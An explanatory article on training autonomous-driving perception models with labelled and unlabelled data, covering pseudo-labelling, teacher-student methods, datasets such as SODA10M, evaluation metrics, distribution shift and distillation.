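# Training safety-critical perception models on labelled and unlabelled data: effects on generalisation and failure

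## What is hybrid training, and why is it used for driving footage?

Hybrid training means training one model on both labelled and unlabelled data, at the same time or in successive stages. In driving, the model is usually a perception model, a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes with radar or laser measurements, into a description of the road. Car makers and researchers use hybrid training because a single test car records far more footage than people can label, and because the labelled footage rarely covers every city, season and hour in which the car will drive.

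A camera behind a windscreen captures a frame showing a wet street, two cars ahead, a parked van and a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. The software receives only a grid of colour values. A detector must use that grid to produce a box around each object, usually as four numbers (two for the top-left corner, then the width and the height), with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which outlines the road, kerb and person. Depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance. A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, and a nearby child can fill as many pixels as an adult further away, so the model has to learn depth from indirect cues.

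### Missed objects and false alarms

The detector can go wrong on the pedestrian by producing no box, which is a miss or false negative. It can also put a box on empty road, which is a false alarm or false positive. Simple mechanics show why engineers usually fear the miss more. If a car drives at speed v towards a stationary object at distance R, and t seconds pass between sensing and braking, then stopping in time takes a steady deceleration of

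a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) grades perception errors with relations of this kind and sets t at 0.3 seconds. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) with the pedestrian 25 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of 1.4 m/s², which passengers would barely mind. If it holds its speed for two seconds, the gap shrinks to 9 metres and the deceleration needed rises to 4.8 m/s². After another half second it needs over 12 m/s², which exceeds the paper's emergency braking limit of 10 m/s².

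A false alarm can instead make a car brake unnecessarily. In one recording from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, a tracker reported a phantom object for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues calculate that braking for it would have reduced the car's speed by a total of 7.2 m/s (about 26 km/h), although the braking needed at any one moment stayed moderate. They worked offline, without a driving system that might have recovered from the error. They also treat a false alarm as causing unnecessary braking but no real danger, which ignores the risk to the driver behind.

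US regulators check for both errors. In 2024, NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, issued a braking rule with separate test procedures for pedestrians and false activation. A later notice in the Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), describes the rule as requiring automatic braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles.

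### Where the labels come from

A labelled frame is an image with a right answer that a person has supplied or checked, while an unlabelled frame is just the image. A pseudo-label is a model's prediction that training treats as the right answer. The teacher model produces the pseudo-labels, and the student model trains on them. Usually only predictions above a confidence threshold become pseudo-labels.

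Human labels, like pseudo-labels, can start as machine output. *SODA10M* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving dataset of the same name, built for methods that learn from unlabelled images. For its human labels, a detector drew coarse boxes, annotators kept or corrected them, and senior annotators reviewed the result. The human check distinguishes these labels from pseudo-labels, and it is the slow part of the process. Han and colleagues estimate that a car with five cameras, each saving two images a second, collects 288,000 images in an eight-hour day, and that ten experienced annotators would need about 136 days to box the objects in them, or roughly 210 images per person per day.

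The gap has not closed since. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) started with 1,218,990 raw frames, of which 156,345 were usable. They annotated 750 by hand, less than half of one per cent of the usable frames, and kept them all for testing. For training, they used SAM3, a large vision model too slow to run in a car, to pseudo-label the remaining frames, then trained YOLOv8, a fast detector, on the result. YOLOv8 came with the categories of COCO, a labelled collection of everyday photographs. So this is hybrid training in successive stages, with none of their hand-labelled driving frames in the training data.

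Researchers sort the methods into families by what data enters and when. In semi-supervised learning, the model learns its task from labelled and unlabelled examples together, and pseudo-label training, which goes back to the 1960s, is the oldest version. (The usual abbreviation also stands for self-supervised learning, so it pays to write both out.)

In self-supervised pre-training, the model first trains on unlabelled images, using targets computed from the images themselves instead of boxes or classes. In contrastive learning, a common form, the model receives two altered copies of one image, such as a crop and a recoloured version, and learns to produce similar features for both and different features for other images. This stage trains the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into general features. A later stage trains the model for its task using human labels.

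In unsupervised domain adaptation, the labels come from one setting, but the model will work in another that supplies only unlabelled data. For example, the training data might combine bounding boxes from sunny streets with unlabelled footage of the same streets at night. The term describes this situation more than a training mechanism. Engineers may well use pseudo-labels to handle it, so one experiment can count as both semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation.

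### What SODA10M contains

SODA10M is an example of that overlap. It has 10 million unlabelled images and 20,000 labelled ones, of which 5,000 are for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. That gives 2,000 unlabelled images for every labelled training image. Taxi drivers collected the footage with phones and dashboard recorders, at one frame every ten seconds, during 27,833 hours of driving. Han and colleagues then selected the 10 million images from about 100 million to make the dataset more balanced.

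The parts differ sharply in what they show. The percentages below come from the counts that Han and colleagues publish, rounded.

| | Labelled, training | Labelled, validation | Labelled, testing | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Cities | Shanghai | Shanghai 52%, Shenzhen 29%, Guangzhou 19% | Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou | 32 cities, mostly in eastern China |
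| Roads | City streets | City streets 32%, highway 55%, country roads 13% | City streets 46%, highway 44%, country roads 10% | City streets 71%, highway 12%, country roads 12%, residential 5% |
| Weather | Clear | Clear 40%, overcast 47%, rain 13% | Clear 50%, overcast 35%, rain 15% | Clear 56%, overcast 34%, rain 8%, snow 2% |
| Hours | Day | Day 67%, night 33% | Day 70%, night 30% | Day 65%, night 27%, dawn or dusk 8% |

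(The published city counts for the test images add up to 9,000 instead of 10,000, so the table gives no shares there.)

Han and colleagues deliberately limited the labelled training images in SODA10M to city streets in clear daylight, to test whether unlabelled footage could make up for what the labels lack. A detector trained on the labels alone did about half as well at night as by day. Only about 22% of the unlabelled images show city streets in clear daylight, and many of those come from other cities. Han and colleagues acknowledge that snow, dawn, dusk and residential streets appear only in the unlabelled images, so researchers cannot use SODA10M to check whether a model has improved on them.

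### The scores

Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. In a hypothetical batch of frames containing 40 pedestrians, a detector draws 36 pedestrian boxes, of which 30 fit a real pedestrian. Recall is 30/40, or 75%, and precision is 30/36, or about 83%. If a higher confidence threshold leaves only 21 boxes, 20 of them right, precision rises to about 95% but recall falls to 50%. The detector now misses half the pedestrians, yet it would appear to have improved if judged on precision alone.

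The 2025 paper *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* describes a real street scene in which the detector found five objects and missed four, including a cyclist. All five detections were correct, so precision was 100%, but recall was 56%.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region matches the true one. It divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together, so perfect agreement scores 1 and separate regions score 0. In detection, a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5. In segmentation, testers compute the IoU for each class and average over the classes to get the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

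Mean average precision, or mAP, is the headline score for detectors. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step traces a curve of precision P against recall R, and average precision is the area under it:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR.

Mean average precision (mAP) is an average over classes and, in the widely used COCO convention, also over overlap limits from 0.50 to 0.95. Each class has equal weight, so the tricycles in SODA10M (227 in the training images) count as much towards mAP as the cars (23,456). mAP also summarises the whole precision-recall curve, but a driving system runs at a single confidence threshold.

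mAP also doesn't account for where an error happens. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. When they sorted errors by the braking or steering each would require, 65% to 93% fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The exact shares depend on thresholds they chose themselves, but most of what changes an mAP score may have little bearing on a crash. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) similarly argues that evaluation should concentrate on pedestrians near the car, and that the main objective is to avoid missing them.

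Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives a hundred boxes a score of 0.8, about eighty of them should be real. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual success, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines it for classifiers, where success means accuracy. For detectors, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, precision takes the place of accuracy:

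ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |precision_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and N the number in all. Only boxes enter this sum. A pedestrian for whom the detector drew no box adds nothing to the error, however dangerous the miss, so a detector can be well calibrated and still have poor recall.

Calibration can worsen in bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that the calibration error of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain, while detectors of the YOLO family kept a low error throughout. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street images in which remapping the confidence scores improved calibration, but the boxes stayed less accurate. It also cites a detector whose errors were mostly missed objects on data from a different source than its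 training set.

### How the road can differ from the training data

A difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. It helps to split the probability of meeting a given object in a given image into two factors:

p(image, object) = p(object) × p(image | object).

Fog changes p(image | object) because the same cars and people appear with fainter edges and less contrast. On highway footage from Gohari and colleagues, YOLOv8 scored 34.9 mAP in direct sunlight and 16.8 in fog before any training on their pseudo-labels. On their rural footage, it scored higher in fog (53.1) than in sunlight (48.8). Each score comes from 30 frames and the traffic differed between drives, so these results show that fog can halve a score, but that knowing a scene is foggy isn't enough to predict the score.

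If cyclists are more common than in the training data, p(object) changes even though they look the same. SODA10M shows the reverse shift, with cyclists falling from about 16% of labelled objects in the training images to 7% in the validation images. Trucks rise from 10% to 26%, presumably because more than half of the validation images show highways. For a car going from the validation roads to the Shanghai streets in the training images, the share of objects that are cyclists would more than double. A detector that learned that cyclists are rare may give an ambiguous shape a low score, and a confidence threshold tuned on the old roads will then discard real cyclists.

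An unfamiliar vehicle is a harder case because the training labels never included that kind of object. SODA10M has six classes: car, truck, pedestrian, tram, cyclist and tricycle. A detector limited to these classes can only label a street sweeper as one of them, such as a truck, or miss it. A teacher with the same six classes has the same limitation, however much footage it labels. SAM3 accepts category names as text, so it has no fixed list of classes, but Gohari and colleagues still had to merge its outputs into eight classes because YOLOv8 and the other detector in their comparison could not output the rest.

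In practice, the shifts occur together. SODA10M's validation images differ from its training images in light, weather, city and share of trucks, so an engineer cannot tell from a lower validation score alone which difference caused the drop. Because the class list stays the same throughout, SODA10M also cannot be used to test how a model handles new kinds of object.

### Why a million frames are not a million examples

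Most of the theory behind training and testing assumes that samples are drawn independently from the same source. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes this as the standard assumption in driving perception too, and lists ways in which driving data breaks it. The most obvious is that neighbouring video frames look alike. Gohari and colleagues recorded ten frames per second, found that frames 0.1 seconds apart were nearly identical, and kept two per second. The repetition is worse when a car is waiting at a red light. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a driving model that combines images with language, thins such stretches by keeping about √L frames from each run of L near-identical ones, with a minimum of two, so a hundred frames at a red light become ten. This removed about 15% of the training frames.

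A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. Suppose n frames come from drives of m frames each, and scores on two frames from one drive have correlation ρ. An average over the n frames is then only as reliable as one over

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 1,000 frames from ten drives and an invented ρ of 0.5, that comes to about 20.

This matters especially for the unlabelled data. nuScenes has labels on two frames a second, and adding the frames in between as unlabelled data makes the training set much larger but adds hardly any new streets. SODA10M's frames are ten seconds apart, which avoids most of this repetition. Experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than the number of images for pre-training.

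Repetition in driving footage also makes tests less reliable. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) quotes an engineer who had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation, which puts near-identical images in both sets. The remedy is to keep all images from a recording in the same set. Han and colleagues did this with SODA10M by never dividing images from one car on one day between sets.

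Separate recordings can still cover the same streets. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), about 80% of nuScenes validation samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, and some models that draw road maps from camera images lost more than 45 points of mAP once training and test streets were separate. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same weakness in NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that plan the car's path, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Planners that use cameras or laser scanners lost 3.4 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale when they trained on other streets, mostly at places the original training data had covered. A model can memorise roads because they don't move, but pedestrians do, and neither study measures how much a pedestrian detector gains from knowing the street. It would still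 be prudent to keep test streets out of both the labelled and unlabelled training data.

More driving brings new situations, but slowly. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company, for unusual events such as animals or furniture on the road, special vehicles and sudden cut-ins. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut that to about 0.03%. Ten times the mileage should give about ten times as many such events, but they would still be about 0.03% of the pool, so a training run that samples frames at random will rarely draw one. Finding them takes a deliberate search, and Waymo's relied on labels from its own models, so it could miss objects that those models had failed to detect.

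## How does a model train on pseudo-labels?

Engineers first train an ordinary detector, the teacher, on the labelled frames alone until its predictions are usable. They run the teacher over unlabelled frames, discard the predictions they don't trust, and keep the rest as pseudo-labels. They train a student detector on the human labels and pseudo-labels together. The student can then become the teacher and label the frames again.

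For example, an unlabelled frame might contain two cars and a pedestrian. The teacher predicts four boxes: a car (confidence 0.96), a second box around the same car (0.90), the other car (0.85) and the pedestrian (0.55). Software removes the duplicate and every box below a confidence threshold of 0.7. The student then trains on the frame with only the two cars labelled, so the pedestrian counts as background during training.

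The steps can run one after another or all at once. *PseudoProp* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method for driving video, runs them one after another. The student trains on the pseudo-labelled frames, then on the human labels to correct for errors in the pseudo-labels, and then replaces the teacher for another round. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German cities, the second round raised the score from 21.6 to 22.6 mAP.

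*Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps both models running. It first trains the detector on labelled images, a stage called "burn-in", then copies it into a teacher and a student. From then on, the teacher labels each new batch just before the student trains on it. *End-to-End Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Soft Teacher* (2021) describes another design that works continuously, and reports a gain of 1.3 points over a version with separate stages.

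### One loss for two kinds of frame

The loss is a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from their targets, and each training step adjusts the student's weights to lower it. With two kinds of frame, the loss has two parts:

L = L_labelled + λ L_unlabelled.

L_labelled compares the model's predictions with human labels, and L_unlabelled compares them with pseudo-labels. When λ = 0, the model trains only on the human labels. A larger λ gives the pseudo-labels more influence, including the wrong ones.

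λ works together with the batch ratio, which is the mix of labelled and unlabelled frames in each training step. Suppose a step uses one labelled frame and four unlabelled ones, with λ = 1. If the software averages the loss within each set, the labelled frame counts as much as the four unlabelled frames together. If it adds up the losses instead, the unlabelled frames count four times as much. A published value of λ therefore means little without the batch ratio and the averaging rule.

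The ratio also determines how often the labelled images repeat. At one labelled image to four unlabelled ones, a single pass through SODA10M's unlabelled images would use each labelled training image 500 times, which makes them easy for the student to memorise.

The exact value of λ may matter less than the confidence threshold a pseudo-label must meet to affect the loss. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors for sorting waste. Varying λ between 0.5 and 2 changed mAP by less than one point, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 lowered it by 3.4 to 4.6 points. Thresholds don't transfer easily between models, though, because calibration differs.

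### An easy image for the teacher, a hard one for the student

If the teacher and the student had similar weights and received the same image, the pseudo-label would mostly repeat what the student already predicts. Consistency training avoids this by altering the image differently for each model. The teacher receives a lightly altered copy, perhaps flipped left to right, on which its predictions should be reliable. The student receives a strongly altered copy, with changed colours, blur or blanked-out patches, and is trained to match the teacher's prediction.

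In the invented frame, the teacher might find the second car in a clear copy, while the student has to find it with a grey patch over the front half. The student has to use the rest of the car, which should help when a real van covers the front half. If an alteration moves objects in the image, their boxes have to change to match, so flipping the image means flipping the boxes too.

Training a model to make matching predictions isn't enough on its own, because the predictions can match and still be wrong. An earlier method, CSD, trained a detector to give matching predictions for an image and its mirror image. When Liu and colleagues re-implemented it on COCO with 10% of the images labelled, it scored 22.5 mAP, while a detector trained only on the labelled images scored 23.9. Unbiased Teacher, which combines the two altered copies with filtered pseudo-labels and a steadier teacher, scored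 31.5.

### The moving-average teacher

If the teacher simply copied the student after every step, one bad batch could spoil the pseudo-labels for the next. Unbiased Teacher therefore updates the teacher slowly:

θ_teacher = α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student.

Here θ stands for all the weights in a network, and α is a number just below 1. The loss changes only the student's weights, while the teacher's are updated only through this average.

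In the unrolled formula, the student from k steps ago has a weight of (1 − α)α^k. With α = 0.999, the newest student contributes 0.1% and the average covers roughly 1/(1 − α) = 1,000 steps. The weights shrink gradually with age, with the last 1,000 steps holding about 63% of the total and the last 3,000 about 95%.

Liu and colleagues compare the teacher, which averages past versions of the student, to a committee. They found that it was consistently more accurate than the student. Averaging smooths out brief errors, but an error that persists in the student for several thousand steps will end up in the teacher and then in the pseudo-labels.

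The gains on COCO were large when labels were scarce. With 1% of the images labelled, Unbiased Teacher scored 20.8 mAP, compared with 9.1 for a model trained only on the labelled images. With 10% labelled, the gain fell from 11.7 points to 7.6.

Some of the improvement after burn-in can come from the extra training itself, because the student also keeps training on the labelled images. Yang and colleagues tested this with EfficientTeacher, another continuous method. On the waste images, the detector scored 32.5 mAP after burn-in and 34.8 after a second stage with pseudo-labels. A copy trained only on human labels in the second stage reached 35.1, so the unlabelled images gave no measurable benefit. On VisDrone, a set of images taken from drones, pseudo-labels did help, with the detector reaching 10.8 mAP, compared with 9.6 after longer training on labels alone. Each figure comes from a single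 run, so small differences could be chance, but comparing a student only with its own starting point isn't a fair test of pseudo-labels.

### What detection adds to classification

For an image classifier, a pseudo-label is a single class for the whole image. For an object detector, pseudo-labels must give the class and position of each object. Detectors also tend to draw several boxes around the same object, and nearly all of each image is background that they should ignore.

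Duplicates are the easiest to deal with. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Unbiased Teacher does this before applying the confidence threshold. Without it, the car in the invented frame would have two pseudo-labels, and the student would learn to draw two boxes.

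Box positions are harder to filter, because the confidence score mostly reflects the class. A detector can be 96% sure that something is a car and still draw a box that cuts off its rear. A threshold on the score won't catch that error, so Liu and colleagues left box positions out of L_unlabelled. The student still learns to classify objects from unlabelled images, but it learns where to draw the boxes only from human labels. They had some evidence that human labels were enough for this. With 1% or 5% of COCO labelled, the parts of the detector that classify regions overfitted (they did well on the training images and poorly on new ones), while the parts that adjust the boxes did not.

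Soft Teacher also uses the box positions. It shifts each candidate box slightly, several times, and the teacher corrects every shifted copy. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) explains that the spread of the corrected boxes serves as a measure of reliability. If the corrected boxes nearly coincide, the teacher's estimate of the object's edges is stable and the student can train on the position. *Revisiting Class Imbalance for End-to-end Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2023) addresses the same problem and also shifts the boxes, but it keeps the corrected box with the largest area.

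A detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes many regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. About 70% of the training examples are background, according to a figure cited by Liu and colleagues, and people make up about 30% of the objects in COCO. A teacher trained on few labels is biased towards predicting background and common classes such as people. Its pseudo-labels carry the same bias, so the student learns an exaggerated version of the imbalance.

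Unbiased Teacher counters this with the focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the student gives to the target class. With γ = 2, a common choice, an easy piece of road with p = 0.95 keeps 0.25% of its loss, while a difficult cyclist with p = 0.3 keeps 49%. Rare and difficult objects then have more influence on training. But a wrong pseudo-label can also have a low p, so the focal loss relies on a good filter.

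Soft Teacher instead adjusts how much each background region counts. When a region the student proposes matches no pseudo-label, the teacher estimates how likely it is to be background, and this estimate weights the loss on that region. In the invented frame, empty road might get 0.99 and the region around the discarded pedestrian 0.4, so training the student to ignore her would count less than half as much as training it to ignore the road. On COCO, this weighting added 2.4 points, and the check on box positions brought the score to 34.2 mAP. Using the student's estimate in place of the teacher's made the result worse.

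These designs depend on the detector they were built for. *Unbiased Teacher v2* (2022) reports that the original method did worse on a detector that predicts boxes without starting from template boxes.

### Pseudo-labels for laser scans

Many test cars also carry lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points. The boxes in this data are three-dimensional, and a distant pedestrian may consist of only a handful of points. Training methods for lidar still follow the teacher-student pattern. For example, *GeoTeacher* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds two components to existing methods.

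One component of GeoTeacher transfers information about an object's shape from the teacher to the student. It takes each pseudo-labelled box, viewed from above, and picks out the centre, the corners and the midpoints of the edges. It then measures how similar each network's internal features are at every pair of these points, producing one table of similarities for the teacher and one for the student. The added loss is the average difference between the two tables, multiplied by the confidence of the pseudo-label. The student thus learns how a car's front corner relates to its rear edge, as well as where the box is.

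The other component alters the objects themselves. It divides each box into eight blocks and thins out or deletes the points in some of them, which imitates an object partly hidden behind another. In unlabelled scans, it alters only boxes with a score above 0.7. It is also less likely to alter objects farther from the car, because they have few points.

Li and colleagues used ONCE, a dataset with 5,000 labelled training scans and up to a million unlabelled ones. Each training step used one labelled scan and four unlabelled scans, with λ = 1. A detector trained on the labelled scans alone scored 51.9 mAP. PTPM, an existing method whose teacher processes the scene in high-resolution patches, scored 60.8 with 100,000 unlabelled scans and 62.7 with a million. Adding GeoTeacher raised these scores to 62.7 and 65.7. With 100,000 unlabelled scans, adding GeoTeacher's shape information therefore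 improved PTPM about as much as adding 900,000 more scans.

When Li and colleagues added GeoTeacher to a different method, ProficientTeacher, the overall score for pedestrians rose, but the score for those more than 50 metres away fell. It fell by 3.1, 3.8 and 3.3 points with 100,000, 500,000 and a million unlabelled scans, so this is unlikely to be chance. When they added GeoTeacher to PTPM, the score for these distant pedestrians rose by about 5 to 6 points each time. The drop matters because a car at highway speed needs well over 50 metres to stop. The distance rule was supposed to protect exactly these objects, but the paper doesn't discuss the drop.

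Li and colleagues also report that, on the Waymo Open Dataset, a student with labels for half of the training drives scored 66.4, while a plain detector with labels for all of them scored 62.4. I would not rely on that comparison, because in the same table the plain detector scores 53.1 with a fifth of the labelled half and only 48.8 with all of that half. More labels of the same kind should not lower the score by four points, so either an entry is wrong or the training differed.

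### Labels from earlier and later frames

In all these designs, the teacher has little information that the student lacks. Labelling the footage offline can give it more. A car has to detect a pedestrian in the current frame, but a program that labels recorded video can also use later frames.

PseudoProp uses neighbouring video frames to recover objects that the teacher missed in camera images. Suppose the teacher detects a person in frames 1 and 3 but misses her in frame 2, where a tree partly covers her. A second network estimates how each pixel moves between frames, and PseudoProp uses these estimates to shift the boxes from frames 1 and 3 into frame 2. Frame 2 then has two candidate boxes for her.

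Shifting boxes around can also spread mistakes, so PseudoProp checks them. It compares the image content at a box's old and new positions and multiplies the score by their similarity, a number between 0 and 1. It groups boxes of the same class that have an IoU above 0.5 and averages their positions and scores. Finally, it lowers the average score C if few frames supplied a box:

C_new = C × min(B, K + 1) / (K + 1),

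where B is the number of boxes in the group and K the number of neighbouring frames, here two.

Suppose the two boxes for the person each start with a score of 0.8, and a similarity of 0.9 reduces both to 0.72. Two of the three possible frames supplied a box, so the final score is 0.48. Suppose the teacher also mistakes a billboard for a truck, with a score of 0.84, but only in frame 2. Because only one of the three frames supplied a box, the final score is 0.28. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the person and remove the billboard. It would also remove a real person whom the teacher had found only once. If the teacher misses someone in all three frames, there is no box to shift.

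Hu and colleagues tested this on 2,975 short clips from Cityscapes, each with one labelled frame. The detector scored 19.0 mAP with labels alone. Ordinary pseudo-labels on one extra frame per clip raised that to 22.2 after two rounds, and PseudoProp reached 22.6, so most of the gain came from the pseudo-labels themselves and motion added a little. The 7.4% improvement reported in the abstract is a relative gain at a strict overlap limit of 0.75 (23.1 against 21.5), from a variant that also carried human labels into neighbouring frames. On overall mAP, that variant tied with the closest competing method at 23.1.

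Adding more pseudo-labelled frames didn't help much either. After one round, PseudoProp scored 21.6 with one extra frame per clip and 21.7 with two or three. Hu and colleagues suggest that the additional labels brought in more noise. The extra frames also added little variety because they all came from the same 30-frame clips.

The motion estimates were least reliable for some of the objects that matter most. Hu and colleagues used them to shift 2,167 human-drawn boxes forward one frame and back again, and the resulting boxes overlapped the originals with an average IoU of 0.81. The overlap was higher for buses and trucks than for other objects, while groups of people were difficult because they block one another from view. Nearly half of the boxes that ended up with no overlap belonged to small objects.

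Lidar has another advantage, which is that scans from different moments can be merged. In Li and colleagues' X-Ray Teacher, merged scans reconstruct the complete shape of an object that any single scan shows only in part. The teacher labels the complete shape, and the student learns to find the object from the partial view it will have on the road.

### Labels from a text prompt

Large pre-trained models offer a third source of pseudo-labels. Someone can type "pedestrian, cyclist, truck" into an open-vocabulary detector, such as the SAM3 model that Gohari and colleagues used, and get boxes without training a teacher first. Such a model is attractive because it has already learned from far more images than any driving dataset contains, and doesn't inherit the gaps in a small labelled set.

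Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets*, combine one of these models, Grounding DINO, with a small number of checks. Grounding DINO proposes boxes for every image, along with 256 numbers that describe each box's content. The method links boxes with similar descriptions into a network. A person then judges a few boxes, either naming the class or rejecting the box as background, and the answers spread to similar boxes:

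F = (I − αS)⁻¹ Y = Y + αSY + α²S²Y + …

Y holds the human answers, S holds the similarities between linked boxes, and I is the identity matrix. Each further term carries the answers one link further and, with α below 1, weakens them. (This α is different from the one in the moving average.) If a person rejects one shop-window mannequin, similar mannequins elsewhere become less likely to count as pedestrians. The method recalibrates Grounding DINO's own scores on the labelled images, blends them with F, and keeps the boxes whose blended scores are above a threshold.

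Klees and colleagues put the median time to check a proposed box in Cityscapes at 0.82 seconds, so a person could check a tenth of the boxes in under two hours. The experiments used existing labels instead of a person's answers.

With 1% of COCO images labelled, a detector trained on these pseudo-labels scored 40.5 mAP, close to the 40.9 from full human labelling and about twice the scores of Unbiased Teacher and Soft Teacher. Almost all of this was due to Grounding DINO, which reached 40.1 without the spreading step. The 1% figure does not count the annotated data Grounding DINO had already learned from.

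The results were different for street scenes. The table shows the mAP of YOLOv8-L after training on different labels. KITTI is an older driving dataset from the area around Karlsruhe. The last two rows use new test labels, for which at least 11 people judged each object.

| Test data | Human labels | Grounding DINO, 1% of images labelled | Grounding DINO, 10% | Klees and colleagues, 1% | Klees and colleagues, 10% |
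|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 47.8 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Cityscapes | 30.7 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 23.7 |
| KITTI | 77.7 | 20.9 | 29.4 | 12.7 | 31.1 |
| Cityscapes, new test labels | 33.1 | 25.5 | 25.3 | 21.7 | 27.4 |
| KITTI, new test labels | 21.7 | 23.3 | 24.8 | 12.0 | 28.2 |

On Cityscapes, models trained on human labels score at least 5.7 points higher than models trained on pseudo-labels with either set of test labels. On KITTI, the large gap disappears with the new test labels, which include more objects than the originals. Much of the original gap must therefore reflect which objects KITTI's annotators chose to box, since a model learns those choices from KITTI's labels but not from pseudo-labels.

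Klees and colleagues write that their approach consistently beats Grounding DINO alone, but it does clearly worse than Grounding DINO when 1% of the street images are labelled. For Cityscapes, 1% is about 30 images, and the method uses a fifth of those, about six, to choose its settings, which may be too few.

The spreading step also can't add a box that Grounding DINO never proposed. At a threshold of 0.5 on COCO, Grounding DINO's boxes had a precision of 85% but a recall of 61%, so nearly four in ten labelled objects got no pseudo-label. Adding boxes from two other open-vocabulary models raised recall by only 0.1 points. The three models seem to miss mostly the same objects, so a second large model may find few of the objects that the first one misses.

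Yang and colleagues instead train SAM3 further on the labelled images, about 5% of the total, before it labels the rest. Their six datasets contain X-rays, pigs, fruit, floating waste, household waste and drone images, but no images taken from a car. On household waste, a small YOLOv11 detector scored 37.9 mAP with pseudo-labels from its own teacher and 32.7 with pseudo-labels from SAM3 before the further training. With pseudo-labels from SAM3 after that training, the detector scored 48.9. A large model is therefore not always a better teacher than the detector's own, but training it on a modest number of labels can make it one.

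Two refinements raised the score to 50.5. The first weights each pseudo-label by SAM3's confidence, which added 1.4 points. The second, called zero-gating, handles uncertain boxes such as the pedestrian at 0.55 in the invented frame. The training keeps the box, so the region no longer counts as background, but gives it a weight of zero, so the student doesn't learn that it is a pedestrian either. This added only 0.15 points, but one would not expect a rule about uncertain objects to have much effect on average scores. Zero-gating does not help with objects that SAM3 misses entirely.

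The benefit varied widely between datasets. On the X-rays, the largest of the three students scored 73.0 mAP with human labels alone, 73.3 with its own teacher's labels and 69.8 with SAM3's. Further training raised SAM3's own score there from 0.1 to only 67.5, so its labels came from a model less accurate than the student already was with human labels alone. On the drone images, the closest of the six datasets to traffic, the same student rose from 12.5 to 18.5, compared with 20.3 with full human labelling.

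These results suggest training the large model on local labels before relying on it for street footage. It is unknown whether that would close the gap on Cityscapes, because Klees and colleagues didn't train Grounding DINO further and Yang and colleagues didn't test on driving footage.

### What Waymo has disclosed

A car can't just run the large model, partly because it is too slow. Yang and colleagues measured 2.9 frames per second for SAM3 and 188 for their largest student model on a computer built for robots and vehicles. Training a small model (the student) to reproduce the output of a large one is called distillation, and car companies have good reason to use it whether or not their footage has labels.

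Engineers often combine distillation with training on unlabelled footage, but each can be used without the other. Engineers can distil a large model using only hand-labelled frames, and Unbiased Teacher trains on unlabelled images with a teacher no larger than the student. The training targets can also differ. If a teacher gives an object 0.6 for cyclist, 0.35 for pedestrian and 0.05 for background, a typical pseudo-label is just "cyclist", while distillation may train the student on all three numbers.

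In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), Waymo describes adapting one large model to drive, simulate traffic and judge how well the car drove. The resulting teacher models are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo distils each into a smaller student. The driving student has a structure similar to the large model's, and a separate system in the car checks the paths the student proposes.

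The post also describes how Waymo feeds driving data back into training. The judging model flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives, and the driving model trains on those. This description covers how Waymo corrects the car's driving, but not how it labels a pedestrian whom the perception system missed. Waymo also writes that it once relied heavily on "manual driving data", but this means recordings of human drivers and doesn't show who labelled the frames.

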